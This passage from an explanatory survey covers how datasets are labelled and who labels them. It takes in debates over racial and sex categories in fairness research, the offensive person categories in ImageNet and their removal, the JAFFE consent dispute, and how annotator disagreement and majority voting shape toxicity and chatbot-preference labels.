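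Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested this method, and they accept that neighbourhoods may differ most by something other than race, such as wealth. They suggest checking the groups against people's racial labels, so the method would need those labels at least once. They would also welcome the discovery of a segregated group that nobody had recognised. The method still depends on human choices, because someone has to decide which facts about appearance and class to record.

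Hanna and colleagues agree with most of the diagnosis but call it "a grave error" to replace racial categories with inferred ones. Race has power because people believe in it and act on it. An employer who rejects Black applicants is responding to race as he understands it, and a category based on where people live may not identify the people he rejects. Hanna and colleagues also expect the public to interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies have done with their ancestry results.

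### Can sex be a cause on its own?

A more radical objection concerns attempts to isolate the effect of race or sex. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a famous example from the 1970s, when the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male graduate applicants and only 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within individual departments. It appeared in the totals because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Two invented departments can reproduce these totals. One admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men but only 37.5% of the women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, then 44% of men and 35% of women get in.

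The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses sex discrimination in admissions with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Sex affects which department people apply to, and the department affects whether they get in. Sex may also affect admission directly, and Pearl treats this "direct effect" as the discrimination. To calculate it, one imagines changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department the same. This assumes modularity, meaning that one can change any arrow without altering the others.

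Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for sex, and they use religion to explain why. Suppose a diagram has one arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another from "Catholic" to "believes that the Pope is infallible". One person can be a Catholic and skip Mass, but if Catholicism had nothing to do with the Mass or the papacy, it would no longer be the religion we know. Because these things are part of what Catholicism is, it makes no sense to ask what effect Catholicism has apart from them. The relation is constitutive, as when two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule.

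Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about sex as a social category. They say that part of what it means to be a woman in our society is being expected to prefer some subjects to others, as in the idea that "math is a male-y thing". On their view, a diagram that separates sex from choice of department removes part of the category whose effect it is supposed to measure.

They support this with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not discrimination in the sense that sexism is. It would be if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as less suited to it. Sex discrimination is therefore wrong partly because of the social patterns that the diagram sets aside.

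This is a strong argument against calling the direct effect the whole of the discrimination, but a weaker one against a simple experiment in which researchers send out identical applications under men's and women's names. Such an experiment shows how an admissions committee treats two applications in this world, and does not require a world where sex means something different. A difference in treatment would be worth knowing about even if the committee is responding to everything a woman's name suggests. Hanna and colleagues mention a related approach that treats race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which, such as names, researchers can change.

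Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to keep formal models. They propose diagrams that would show which social facts make up a category, so that people could then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong. They say that a university would also need a moral theory to judge whether its admissions were fair.

### The case for keeping group labels

Without a group label, nobody can calculate a difference between groups. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* points out that fairness methods based on demographic groups depend on data that organisations often do not have. Researchers needed records of patients' race to discover that the health algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, even though the algorithm did not use race. Deleting those records would have hidden the problem without changing the algorithm.

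In another example, from Bowker and Star's own chapter, South Africa charged 710 men and 640 women under its law against interracial sex in the year to June 1967. Of the men, 671 were white, and of the women, 602 were coloured or African. Bowker and Star could show this pattern only by using the government's racial categories.

They also describe a dispute in the United States in the 1990s, when campaigners wanted the census to let people choose more than one race. Many African-American leaders objected, arguing that racism against anyone with black African ancestry was real, whatever geneticists thought of the category, and that Black Americans needed the census figures to obtain resources and justice. In 1997 the government let people choose several races but did not add a "multiracial" category.

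Labels don't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a share $e$ of each has the wrong label. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the outcome, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

If one label in ten is wrong, a true gap of 20 percentage points will look like 16. The error makes discrimination seem smaller but doesn't create a gap where none exists. The formula does not apply when the outcome affects the label, as when people identify differently after an arrest, so researchers need to know how and when the labels were assigned.

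Where companies have no data on race, some researchers want them to infer it. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) tested this idea with information that Uber users had volunteered. It also reports critics' objections that the inferences are inaccurate and that having the data may encourage small adjustments to an algorithm when more radical change is needed. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) discuss the risks that collecting such data creates for individuals and whole communities. Records that can reveal discrimination can also be used to discriminate. South Africa's government, for example, kept the details from black people's passbooks in a central database and used it to control where they went.

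Most of the critics accept that somebody has to measure race. Hanna and colleagues say so explicitly, and Benthall and Haynes want their inferred groups to go into the same fairness formulas. Benthall and Haynes also advise that every racial label come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances, which Hanna and colleagues and the defenders of group labels could accept too. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) proposes a standard form, the CIRCSheet, on which the makers of datasets and models would explain their choice of categories.

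Pearl, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that Berkeley admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, and that the gap disappeared within departments, but they disagree about what such a gap means. Pearl's method removes the effect of department choice before looking for discrimination, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that choice is part of what sex means and can't be removed so easily. A lender faces the same problem when deciding whether a person's neighbourhood is a stand-in for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law article, argues that statistics alone cannot settle what counts as a proxy for race, because the answer depends on moral and political judgment.

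## What did critics find in ImageNet, and were they right?

ImageNet, the collection of photographs whose test set Recht and colleagues tried to rebuild, sorted people into 2,832 categories, including "loser", "snob" and "kleptomaniac". An essay and an art exhibition drew attention to these categories in 2019. The dataset's makers removed most of them. A scientist whose photographs appeared in the exhibition accused the critics of misdescribing his work and using it without permission.

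### From dictionary to dataset

Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, wanted ImageNet to "map out the entire world of objects". Her team took its list of objects from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "auto", and arranges the groups in a hierarchy in which a coffee table is a kind of table. The team set out to find pictures for the nouns.

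*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which Li co-wrote, describes how the team did this. For each noun, the team queried several image search engines, adding related words and translations to get more variety. At the time, search engines relied mostly on captions and tags, so only about 10% of the results showed the right thing. The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the matching pictures, much as Recht and colleagues' workers later did. It gave them the WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia. The team kept a picture if enough workers agreed that it matched, and required more agreement for nouns that are hard to depict. Over 50,000 workers helped check more than 160 million candidates. The finished dataset had about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

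From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to classify pictures from a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. AlexNet won this competition in 2012, and people who say "ImageNet" usually mean this subset. The insults were in the full dataset, and only three of the subset's categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### How insults became categories

WordNet's makers were recording the English language, which has many insulting nouns. Listing "loser" in a dictionary insults no one, but ImageNet attached the word to photographs of particular people. In 2009 the ImageNet team deleted every category whose definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur", but this missed the many insults whose definitions had none of those words.

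The workers' votes didn't remove these categories later, even though nobody can tell from a photograph that someone is a kleptomaniac. Yang and colleagues give several reasons. People tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing, and with so many pictures, some were bound to pass. If three workers must all agree, and each independently says yes to an unsuitable picture one time in ten, one unsuitable picture in a thousand will get through, or ten from a search that returns 10,000 unsuitable pictures.

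Search engines also favour the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian" returned pictures of people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions, so workers could easily agree on these pictures. Workers also had only to pick the pictures that matched a word, not to judge whether the word was a suitable label for a person.

### *Excavating AI* and ImageNet Roulette

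Kate Crawford, who had criticised Twitter data with boyd, spent two years studying image datasets with the artist Trevor Paglen. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) call their method an archaeology of datasets. They examine each dataset at three levels: its taxonomy (how the categories fit together), its individual classes, and its labelled images.

ImageNet's taxonomy divided "adult body" only into male and female, and placed an old word for intersex people under "bisexual", itself a subclass of "sensualist". The classes ranged from plain descriptions such as "trumpeter" to judgements of character such as "hypocrite", and the dataset treated them all alike. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on an aeroplane a "snob". Assistant and associate professors had separate classes, though a promotion doesn't change a person's face. Crawford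 and Paglen compare this way of labelling people to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features.

To show what such labels could do, Crawford and Paglen trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph, and the program labeled each face it found, often insultingly. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that they planned to take the program offline after September 27, saying it had "achieved its aims". The program showed people how a model trained on these labels would describe them, but it was not evidence that anyone else had built such a model.

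Crawford and Paglen conclude that there is "no easy technical 'fix'", because collecting, categorising and labelling images is itself a form of politics. Their example is IBM, which was criticised because its face recognition often failed on darker skin. IBM responded with a dataset of almost a million Flickr photographs, chosen to balance skin tone, age, gender and facial structure. It did not ask the people in the photographs, and three online workers guessed each person's age and gender. Crawford and Paglen say that this kind of diversity simply makes surveillance more efficient.

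The IBM example supports their conclusion better than the insults do. People may object to the police using a face-recognition program even if it makes equally few mistakes for everyone. The insults show only that some words are bad labels for photographs. "Kleptomaniac" is a bad label because a photograph can't show that someone steals compulsively, the way it can show that someone is scuba diving. Crawford and Paglen recognise this difference when they place nouns on a scale from concrete to abstract. Yet they also write that training sets rest on the assumption that all concepts, from "corn" to "losers", are "fixed, universal". Someone building a corn detector only has to assume that people agree well enough about which pictures show corn.

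### The JAFFE photographs

Before turning to ImageNet, Crawford and Paglen explain their three levels with a smaller dataset, JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), which Michael Lyons made with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Lyons objected to how Crawford and Paglen had used and described the pictures, and in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he answered their account line by line.

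Lyons and his two colleagues made JAFFE in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how the brain's visual system represents faces. They wanted to know whether the faces that were similar according to the model also looked similar to people. Ten women posed happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and a neutral face, three or four times each. Each woman took her own pictures while watching her reflection. Sixty Japanese women then rated the pictures from 1 to 5 on each of the six emotion words.

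| What Crawford and Paglen wrote about JAFFE | Lyons's answer |
|---|---|
| Its purpose is to help machine-learning systems recognise emotions. | Its purpose was to compare a model of perception with people's ratings. The original study trained no machine-learning system. |
| It assumes that there are six emotions and a neutral state. | The researchers used six expressions that are common in psychology and never said there were no others. |
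| It assumes a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true emotion. | They studied how viewers saw posed faces, not what the women felt. |
| It is small because researchers could not yet collect pictures from the internet on a large scale. | Pictures from the internet would not have suited the experiment, which needed controlled conditions. |

The ratings also show how often viewers disagreed with the pose. The emotion a woman was posing got the highest rating for 81% of all the pictures, but for only 25% of the fear poses (chance would give 17%). In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants classified one anger pose as anger, compared with 34% of Americans. A file that comes with the pictures includes a warning that expressions are "always admixtures of different emotions".

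Lyons is right about why he and his colleagues made JAFFE. But he also co-wrote the first paper that used it to train a neural network, for the same 1998 conference as the paper that described the dataset. By 2007, many researchers were using it as a benchmark, so he warned them that classifying these pictures was not the same as recognising emotion. Those researchers may well have shared some of the assumptions that Crawford and Paglen describe. But Crawford and Paglen would have needed evidence about how people used the pictures to show this, and they attributed the assumptions to the dataset itself.

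Lyons's other complaint is about consent. The women had agreed to let scientists use their pictures for non-commercial research. In September 2019 Crawford and Paglen showed more than a hundred of the pictures in *Training Humans*, an exhibition at the Fondazione Prada in Milan. They showed JAFFE pictures again in January 2020 at a fashion event in a Paris restaurant. Visitors and journalists photographed the displays, and the faces spread across social media. Getty Images offered for sale a photograph in which one woman, by then a university dean, was recognisable. Lyons persuaded the agency to take it down but could not remove all the other copies.

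The Fondazione Prada replied that the exhibitions were non-commercial scientific research. Lyons disputes this because *Training Humans* sold tickets and a catalogue. Crawford said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could ask to have their picture removed, but Lyons answers that consent has to come first. He has the better argument, especially since Crawford and Paglen criticise IBM for using pictures of "unsuspecting people". They had also hidden the faces in some ImageNet pictures in their essay, so they could have done the same in the exhibition.

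The journal *AI & Society* published the essay, *Excavating AI* (2021), in June 2021 with almost no changes to the text. Lyons complained, and the publisher investigated. According to the article's change history, the editor removed one image and replaced part of another in November because of "copyright and consent concerns". These changes did not settle the dispute over what the essay had said about JAFFE. In *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* (2021), Lyons reports that Paglen had responded on Twitter that September by calling him a harasser and a phrenologist and accusing him of trying to shut down criticism of training data. Lyons says that neither Paglen nor Crawford had addressed his concerns.

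These errors do not affect what Crawford and Paglen found in ImageNet. Lyons sympathises with their overall aims and is sure that some datasets rest on questionable assumptions, but he objects to their putting very different collections into one category. JAFFE's makers designed their pictures for an experiment and knew what each woman had agreed to, whereas ImageNet's makers collected theirs from the web.

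### A history from the makers' own words

One of Lyons's lessons for critics is to read a dataset's documentation. Another group of critics, Denton, Hanna and colleagues, based their study of ImageNet on what its makers had written and said about it. Their earlier paper, *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), proposed studying influential datasets as "infrastructure", something people build their work on and soon stop noticing, as with Bowker and Star's sorting systems. The researchers wanted to know how makers explain their decisions, what circumstances shaped a dataset, how it became an authority, and how people in the field now work with data.

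In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), most of the same team applied this approach to ImageNet. "Genealogy" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for histories of how practices that now seem natural came about and what power relations they involve. The team analysed 15 texts, including papers, talks, slides and a news article, and found three themes.

One belief the critics examine is that more data is better. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, far too many to train on earlier image datasets. After it succeeded, researchers set out to build an "ImageNet" for other kinds of data, such as music and three-dimensional shapes. Denton and colleagues object that if the usual remedy for unfairness is to collect more data, the companies that already have the most data will seem best placed to provide that remedy.

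The second theme is that ImageNet's makers treated the meaning of a picture as obvious. They called search results "10% accurate" and described the workers' task as verification. Denton and colleagues read this as implying that there is one true answer about what a picture shows. That assumption is harmless for many nouns, since anyone would agree that a picture of a dog is a mistake in a search for Burmese cats, but it is a real problem for "snob". The makers must have seen some of this difficulty, because they required more agreement for some nouns than for others.

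The third theme is unseen labour. The team first tried Princeton undergraduates, but one of its members calculated that the work would take them 19 years. Mechanical Turk supplied some 49,000 workers from 167 countries. Li called the service a "godsend", but the makers did not name the workers or say what they paid them. A slide from 2010 includes the question, apparently in jest, of whether the project was "exploiting chained prisoners". Denton and colleagues analysed no texts by the workers, so their study is evidence only of how the makers talked about the work.

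They also think that exposing a dataset's hidden assumptions, as Crawford and Paglen do, is not enough to change how people make datasets. Deleting the label "loser" from ImageNet, for example, does not stop another team from copying a word list and sending it to thousands of anonymous workers.

### What the makers removed

Denton and colleagues describe the makers' clean-up as a response to ImageNet Roulette, noting that the makers removed about half of the pictures of people five days after Roulette's release. But the work had begun earlier. In a post dated September 17, 2019, Yang and colleagues said they had started it in September 2018 and had blocked downloads of the full dataset since January 2019. Crawford and Paglen also report that the pictures of people began disappearing that January. Crawford and Paglen may still have had some influence, because they thank Olga Russakovsky, one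 of ImageNet's makers, among the people who had helped them or discussed these issues with them over the years.

Twelve graduate students from four countries first rated every person category as offensive, sensitive or safe. "Sensitive" meant that a word could offend if misapplied, as with "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Students who were in doubt had to choose one of the stricter ratings. They marked 438 categories as offensive and 1,155 as sensitive, according to The Art Newspaper.

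The makers then asked workers on Mechanical Turk how easily they could form a mental picture of each remaining word, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). They recommended against training models on any category with an average rating below 4.

| Result | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
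| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

The second test is rough. "Daughter" scored 5.0, perhaps because raters thought of their own daughters, although a photograph can't show that a woman is somebody's daughter. "Cotter", an old word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.7 while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because "peasant" is the more familiar word. Yang and colleagues point out both problems. They would have preferred to measure how well pictures can show what a word means, but they used this test because psychologists had already developed procedures for it.

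They also trained a neural network on 143 of the categories to see whether it did better on words that people found easy to picture. It was right 64% of the time for those words and 53% for the rest. The correlation between a word's score and the network's accuracy was only 0.23, so the scores account for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The category "ancient", for people who lived in ancient times, had a low score of 2.5, but the network recognised its pictures 89% of the time. Many of them showed ancient objects, which the network could easily tell apart from photographs of people. High accuracy on a category is therefore poor evidence that the category makes sense.

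Yang and colleagues did not claim to have made ImageNet neutral. They wrote that calling a label "safe" means only that it isn't offensive in itself, and that inferring the label from someone's appearance may still be impossible or unethical. They also found that people with dark skin appeared in 6.2% of the pictures in an average category, but in 66% of the pictures of rappers. They proposed a tool that would let users balance the pictures in a category by gender, skin colour or age.

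### ImageNet since the clean-up

*An Update to the ImageNet Website and Dataset* (ImageNet, 2021) reports that ImageNet's makers removed the rejected categories from the official download. It gives the number removed as 2,702, but the full dataset went from 21,841 categories to 19,167, a difference of 2,674, which matches the table. The 1,000 competition categories stayed the same.

ImageNet's makers also released a version of the competition pictures with blurred faces. They had found 562,626 faces in the pictures, many in the background, even though 997 of the competition's categories have nothing to do with people. Models trained on the blurred version were only slightly less accurate. The makers told VentureBeat that they planned to withdraw the unblurred version (*ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*), but Luccioni and Crawford (2024) report in *The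 Nine Lives of ImageNet* that the website offered both versions.

Luccioni and Crawford found other problems in the cleaned dataset. It still contained 25,593 pictures from removed categories, because some pictures had more than one label. Some pictures from "cover girl", for example, remained under "G-string". The pictures for "rapper" all showed Black men, and those for "sleeper" included people photographed asleep on trains. They also say the makers never defined "safety". The makers did define it for the words that the twelve students rated, but the students did not rate the pictures.

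Luccioni and Crawford's deeper objection is to what they call "automated essentialism", which treats a person's identity as fixed and visible to a machine. They ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labelled a "washerwoman", or a woman holding a child a "mother". Labels such as "stranger" depend on a relationship that no picture of one person can show. This is a good objection to labels for who somebody is, but it is weaker against labels for what somebody is doing. Yang and colleagues had wondered whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball", which a worker could check by looking at the picture.

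The cleaned dataset has not replaced the old one. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular online library and found that only one used the cleaned 2021 version, although 20 of the models were newer than that version. Of the rest, 24 used the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offers, two used a version that left out the smaller categories, and 38 used copies that Google and Microsoft had made for themselves. Microsoft's copy still contained the categories that ImageNet's makers had removed.

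### Did the offensive labels do any harm?

Much of the research with ImageNet used only the 1,000 competition categories. These included three harmless categories of people, so Crawford and Paglen are slightly wrong to say that the competition left out the person category altogether. A model trained on that subset could not label anyone a loser. Yang and colleagues cite studies that found other faults in such models. Some made errors that fit racial stereotypes. Most of the training pictures came from Europe and the United States, and some models did worse on pictures from elsewhere. The offensive labels can't have caused these faults, because the subset did not contain them.

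The 65 models show that people also trained on the full dataset, though all of them used some version of it, so the survey can't tell us how common this was. Developers often train a model on a large dataset first and then adapt it to a task of their own. In a typical neural network, the last step can be written as

$$s = W\,h(x)$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $h(x)$ is a list of numbers the network's earlier layers compute from it, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per category, and $s$ contains a score for each category. A developer who wants to find tumours in scans discards $W$ and trains a new table with rows for "tumour" and "no tumour". The adapted model has no row for "loser", so it can't output that label.

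Training on the old labels still affected $h$, which might retain associations between people's appearance and insulting words. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* argues that such biases carry over, for instance into predictive policing, where a model might associate an identity group with crime. This is possible, but someone would have to test it, for example by training one model on the 2011 version and another on the 2021 version, adapting both to the same task, and comparing their errors for different groups. The difference could be small, because pictures of people made up only about 8% of the full dataset.

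Neither Crawford and Paglen nor Luccioni and Crawford name a deployed product that applied these insults to people. Luccioni and Crawford say nobody can know how many commercial systems used the dataset, so the lack of known cases does not prove there were none. Old copies still circulate. Deleting a dataset can also make its effects harder to investigate, which is one reason Crawford and Paglen kept a copy of ImageNet from before most of the deletions.

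The people in the photographs had a grievance whether or not any product used the labels. ImageNet's makers had taken their pictures from the web without asking, and for ten years anyone could look them up under words such as "loser" and "alcoholic". Balancing the pictures would not have helped, since a "loser" category with equal numbers of men and women is just as insulting. More careful voting by the workers would not have been enough either, because the fault was in the list of words, which the team had taken from a dictionary made for another purpose.

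## Does it matter who labels the data?

"Toxic" is easier to defend as a label for comments than "loser" was for ImageNet's photographs, because some comments drive people out of discussions. But people disagree about which comments do this, so the labels may depend on which annotators a team hired, what instructions it gave them and how it combined their answers.

### Combining several answers into one label

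Many projects get their labels much as the Wikipedia team did, with written instructions, paid annotators and test questions. Others hire a labelling company, or have a second person review each label. Projects pay by the hour or by the item. When several people label the same item, projects usually merge their answers by majority vote.

Voting works well when there is a right answer and most people can find it. If five annotators each have an 80% chance of correctly judging whether a photograph shows a bird, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time.

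Now take a comment that people judge differently. Suppose 80% of the annotators in a pool belong to Group 1, whose members flag the comment as toxic with probability 0.2. The other 20% belong to Group 2, whose members flag it with probability 0.8. An annotator drawn at random then flags it with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The chance that at least three out of five do so is

$$10(0.32)^3(0.68)^2 + 5(0.32)^4(0.68) + (0.32)^5 \approx 0.19$$

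| Annotators drawn from | Chance that one annotator flags the comment | Chance that a majority of five does |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | 20% | 6% |
| 80% Group 1, 20% Group 2 | 32% | 19% |
| Half from each group | 50% | 50% |
| Group 2 only | 80% | 94% |

The comment is the same in every row, but its label depends on the annotator pool. Hiring more annotators from the mixed pool makes the label more predictable without making it more representative of Group 2. With 25 instead of five, the majority flags the comment only about 3% of the time.

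Some projects replace the simple vote with a type of statistical model that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. The model starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates how reliable each annotator is by comparing their answers with those labels. It then recalculates the labels, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, an annotator who is right with probability $q$ gets the weight $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so it takes six of the second kind to outvote one of the first.

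This makes sense for photographs of birds, but the model can't check labels against known right answers, so it treats an annotator who often disagrees with the others as unreliable. If Group 2 disagrees with Group 1 about many comments, the model may give Group 2's members even less influence than their 20% share of the pool.

### Annotators' beliefs and identities

Real groups may not differ as sharply as these two. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no slurs. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

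The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Conservatives also rated these posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44). Some of the posts, such as "Where is white history month?", resemble the opinions the scale measures, and people seldom call their own opinions racist. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the choice of posts, though a real comment filter has to handle such posts too.

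The annotators' own race mattered less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate posts in African American English as more toxic, but found no such difference. Annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate those posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

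In a second study, closer to how projects usually collect labels, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Again, people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist. This time conservatives also found posts in African American English somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

Sap and colleagues then compared these ratings with scores from Jigsaw's Perspective filter. On anti-Black posts, the filter's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This suggests that the filter's scores matched the first group's ratings more closely, but the difference just missed statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot study.

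Later work also suggests that demographic groups are a rough guide to how people label. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped annotators by how they had labelled tweets for sexism. These clusters were not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The paper cites an earlier finding that demographic attributes explain only about 8% of the variation in sexism labels. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), the groups that mattered varied by dataset. So a project could balance its annotators by race and gender and still leave out most people who hold a relevant view.

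### Clients who overrule annotators

Sap and colleagues wanted people's own opinions, so they did not impose a definition of toxicity. Commercial annotators rarely have that freedom. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies and interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture or the label.

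In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled faces for a face-recognition program. The client's email told them to mark each face as male or female, choose an age band, and pick one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no category for people from the Middle East. Yet the annotator managing the project said it was easy and that nobody had asked him any questions about it. The company's founder said that when annotators were unsure, "we usually obey everything that they [the clients] say".

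The Buenos Aires team once had the chance to create its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. The annotators found this uncomfortable and tried to guess what the client would want. One reviewer recalled being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client corrected it, and she concluded that she "had been wrong all along". Questions went from annotators to reviewers, then to team leaders and quality analysts, and then to the client.

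Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients shape the labels far more than annotators' personal views do. Their fieldwork is good evidence of who settled doubtful cases. But it doesn't show how often the client's instructions changed the labels, because they did not ask annotators to label the same pictures without those instructions. The manager in Sofia may have adopted the client's categories without question, or he may have agreed with them. It also isn't always bad for the client to decide, since an insurer knows better than an annotator which kinds of car damage it needs to tell apart.

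In other cases the annotators clearly disagreed with the client. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, many with people in Venezuela who worked through online platforms. One of them, Gonzalo, labelled hateful posts. He said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark his work as wrong if he did. One set of instructions included the line "We value your individual opinion" but ended with a warning that workers who gave "low quality responses" would be banned and not paid. Platform workers had no way to send feedback to clients.

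This limits what a project can achieve by hiring a more varied group of annotators. Latin Americans labelled the posts in Gonzalo's task, but under those rules their labels would still follow the client's idea of hatred.

### People who check a machine's labels

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It reports that workers in poorer countries often suppress their own judgment for fear of losing pay, much as Gonzalo's account suggests. It also argues that majority voting silences minorities. In one experiment it cites, developers could choose the make-up of a simulated jury that judged whether comments were toxic, and changing the make-up altered 14% of the decisions. That is a lot for a website with millions of comments, though most decisions stayed the same.

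The review sorts papers into themes and does not combine their measurements, so it doesn't show how common these problems are. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which favour papers already concerned with whose judgments count. Its claim that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective is too strong, since the outcome depends on who votes. When Munir and colleagues report that people with direct experience of a subject label it more accurately than paid workers, they assume that at least some of these tasks have right answers.

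In some projects, a model proposes the labels and people only confirm or correct them. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. When a model produces millions of examples, people can check only a few of them.

The five-annotator example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suggests "not toxic", and half of the annotators who would have flagged the comment accept the suggestion. The probability that each member of Group 2 flags it then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the probability that a majority of five does so falls from 94% to 32%. The one-half is invented, but a project could measure the real effect by hiding the suggestions from some of its annotators. Without such a comparison, high agreement between the annotators and the model could mean only that the annotators are deferring to it.

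### Ratings of chatbot answers

Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of answers. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) report that annotators disagreed about more than 30% of the examples in two public datasets of such ratings, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), people differ over the length and layout of answers, and over when and how a chatbot should refuse a request; other disagreements are matters of taste.

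Most major public datasets of chatbot ratings contain one person's judgment of each example or a single merged label, so they don't record these disagreements. Xu and colleagues add that since 2022 the developers of major models have almost stopped reporting who their annotators are or how those annotators are trained. This makes it very hard for outsiders to test the ratings behind a commercial chatbot for the patterns that Sap and colleagues found.

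Not all such judgments vary by group. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better of two actions in a range of scenarios. The demographic groups recorded favoured actions that showed a given trait at similar rates.

Some ratings may not express a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. This was one of 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had made one up on the spot in another 14.

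They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. Consistent annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. These stricter ratings are not necessarily better. The filter may select strict people as well as careful ones, because someone who gives nearly every dangerous request a score of 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering produces better models.

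### Methods that keep disagreement

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that datasets should keep differences between annotators when more than one answer is plausible. Plank calls these differences "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that somebody must be wrong. For example, if someone is asked "Everything ok?" and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators could reasonably take the reply as a yes or a no. A single label hides the ambiguity and trains a model to treat only one reading as correct.

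*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) calls the general approach "perspectivism". In the weak version, a project consults several people but still settles on one label. In the strong version, it keeps all their answers when it trains or tests the model.

| Method | What the model learns from | What it keeps of the disagreement |
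|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Nothing |
| Weighted vote | The answer favoured by the annotators judged most reliable | Nothing |
| Soft labels | The share of annotators who gave each answer | How many disagreed, but not who |
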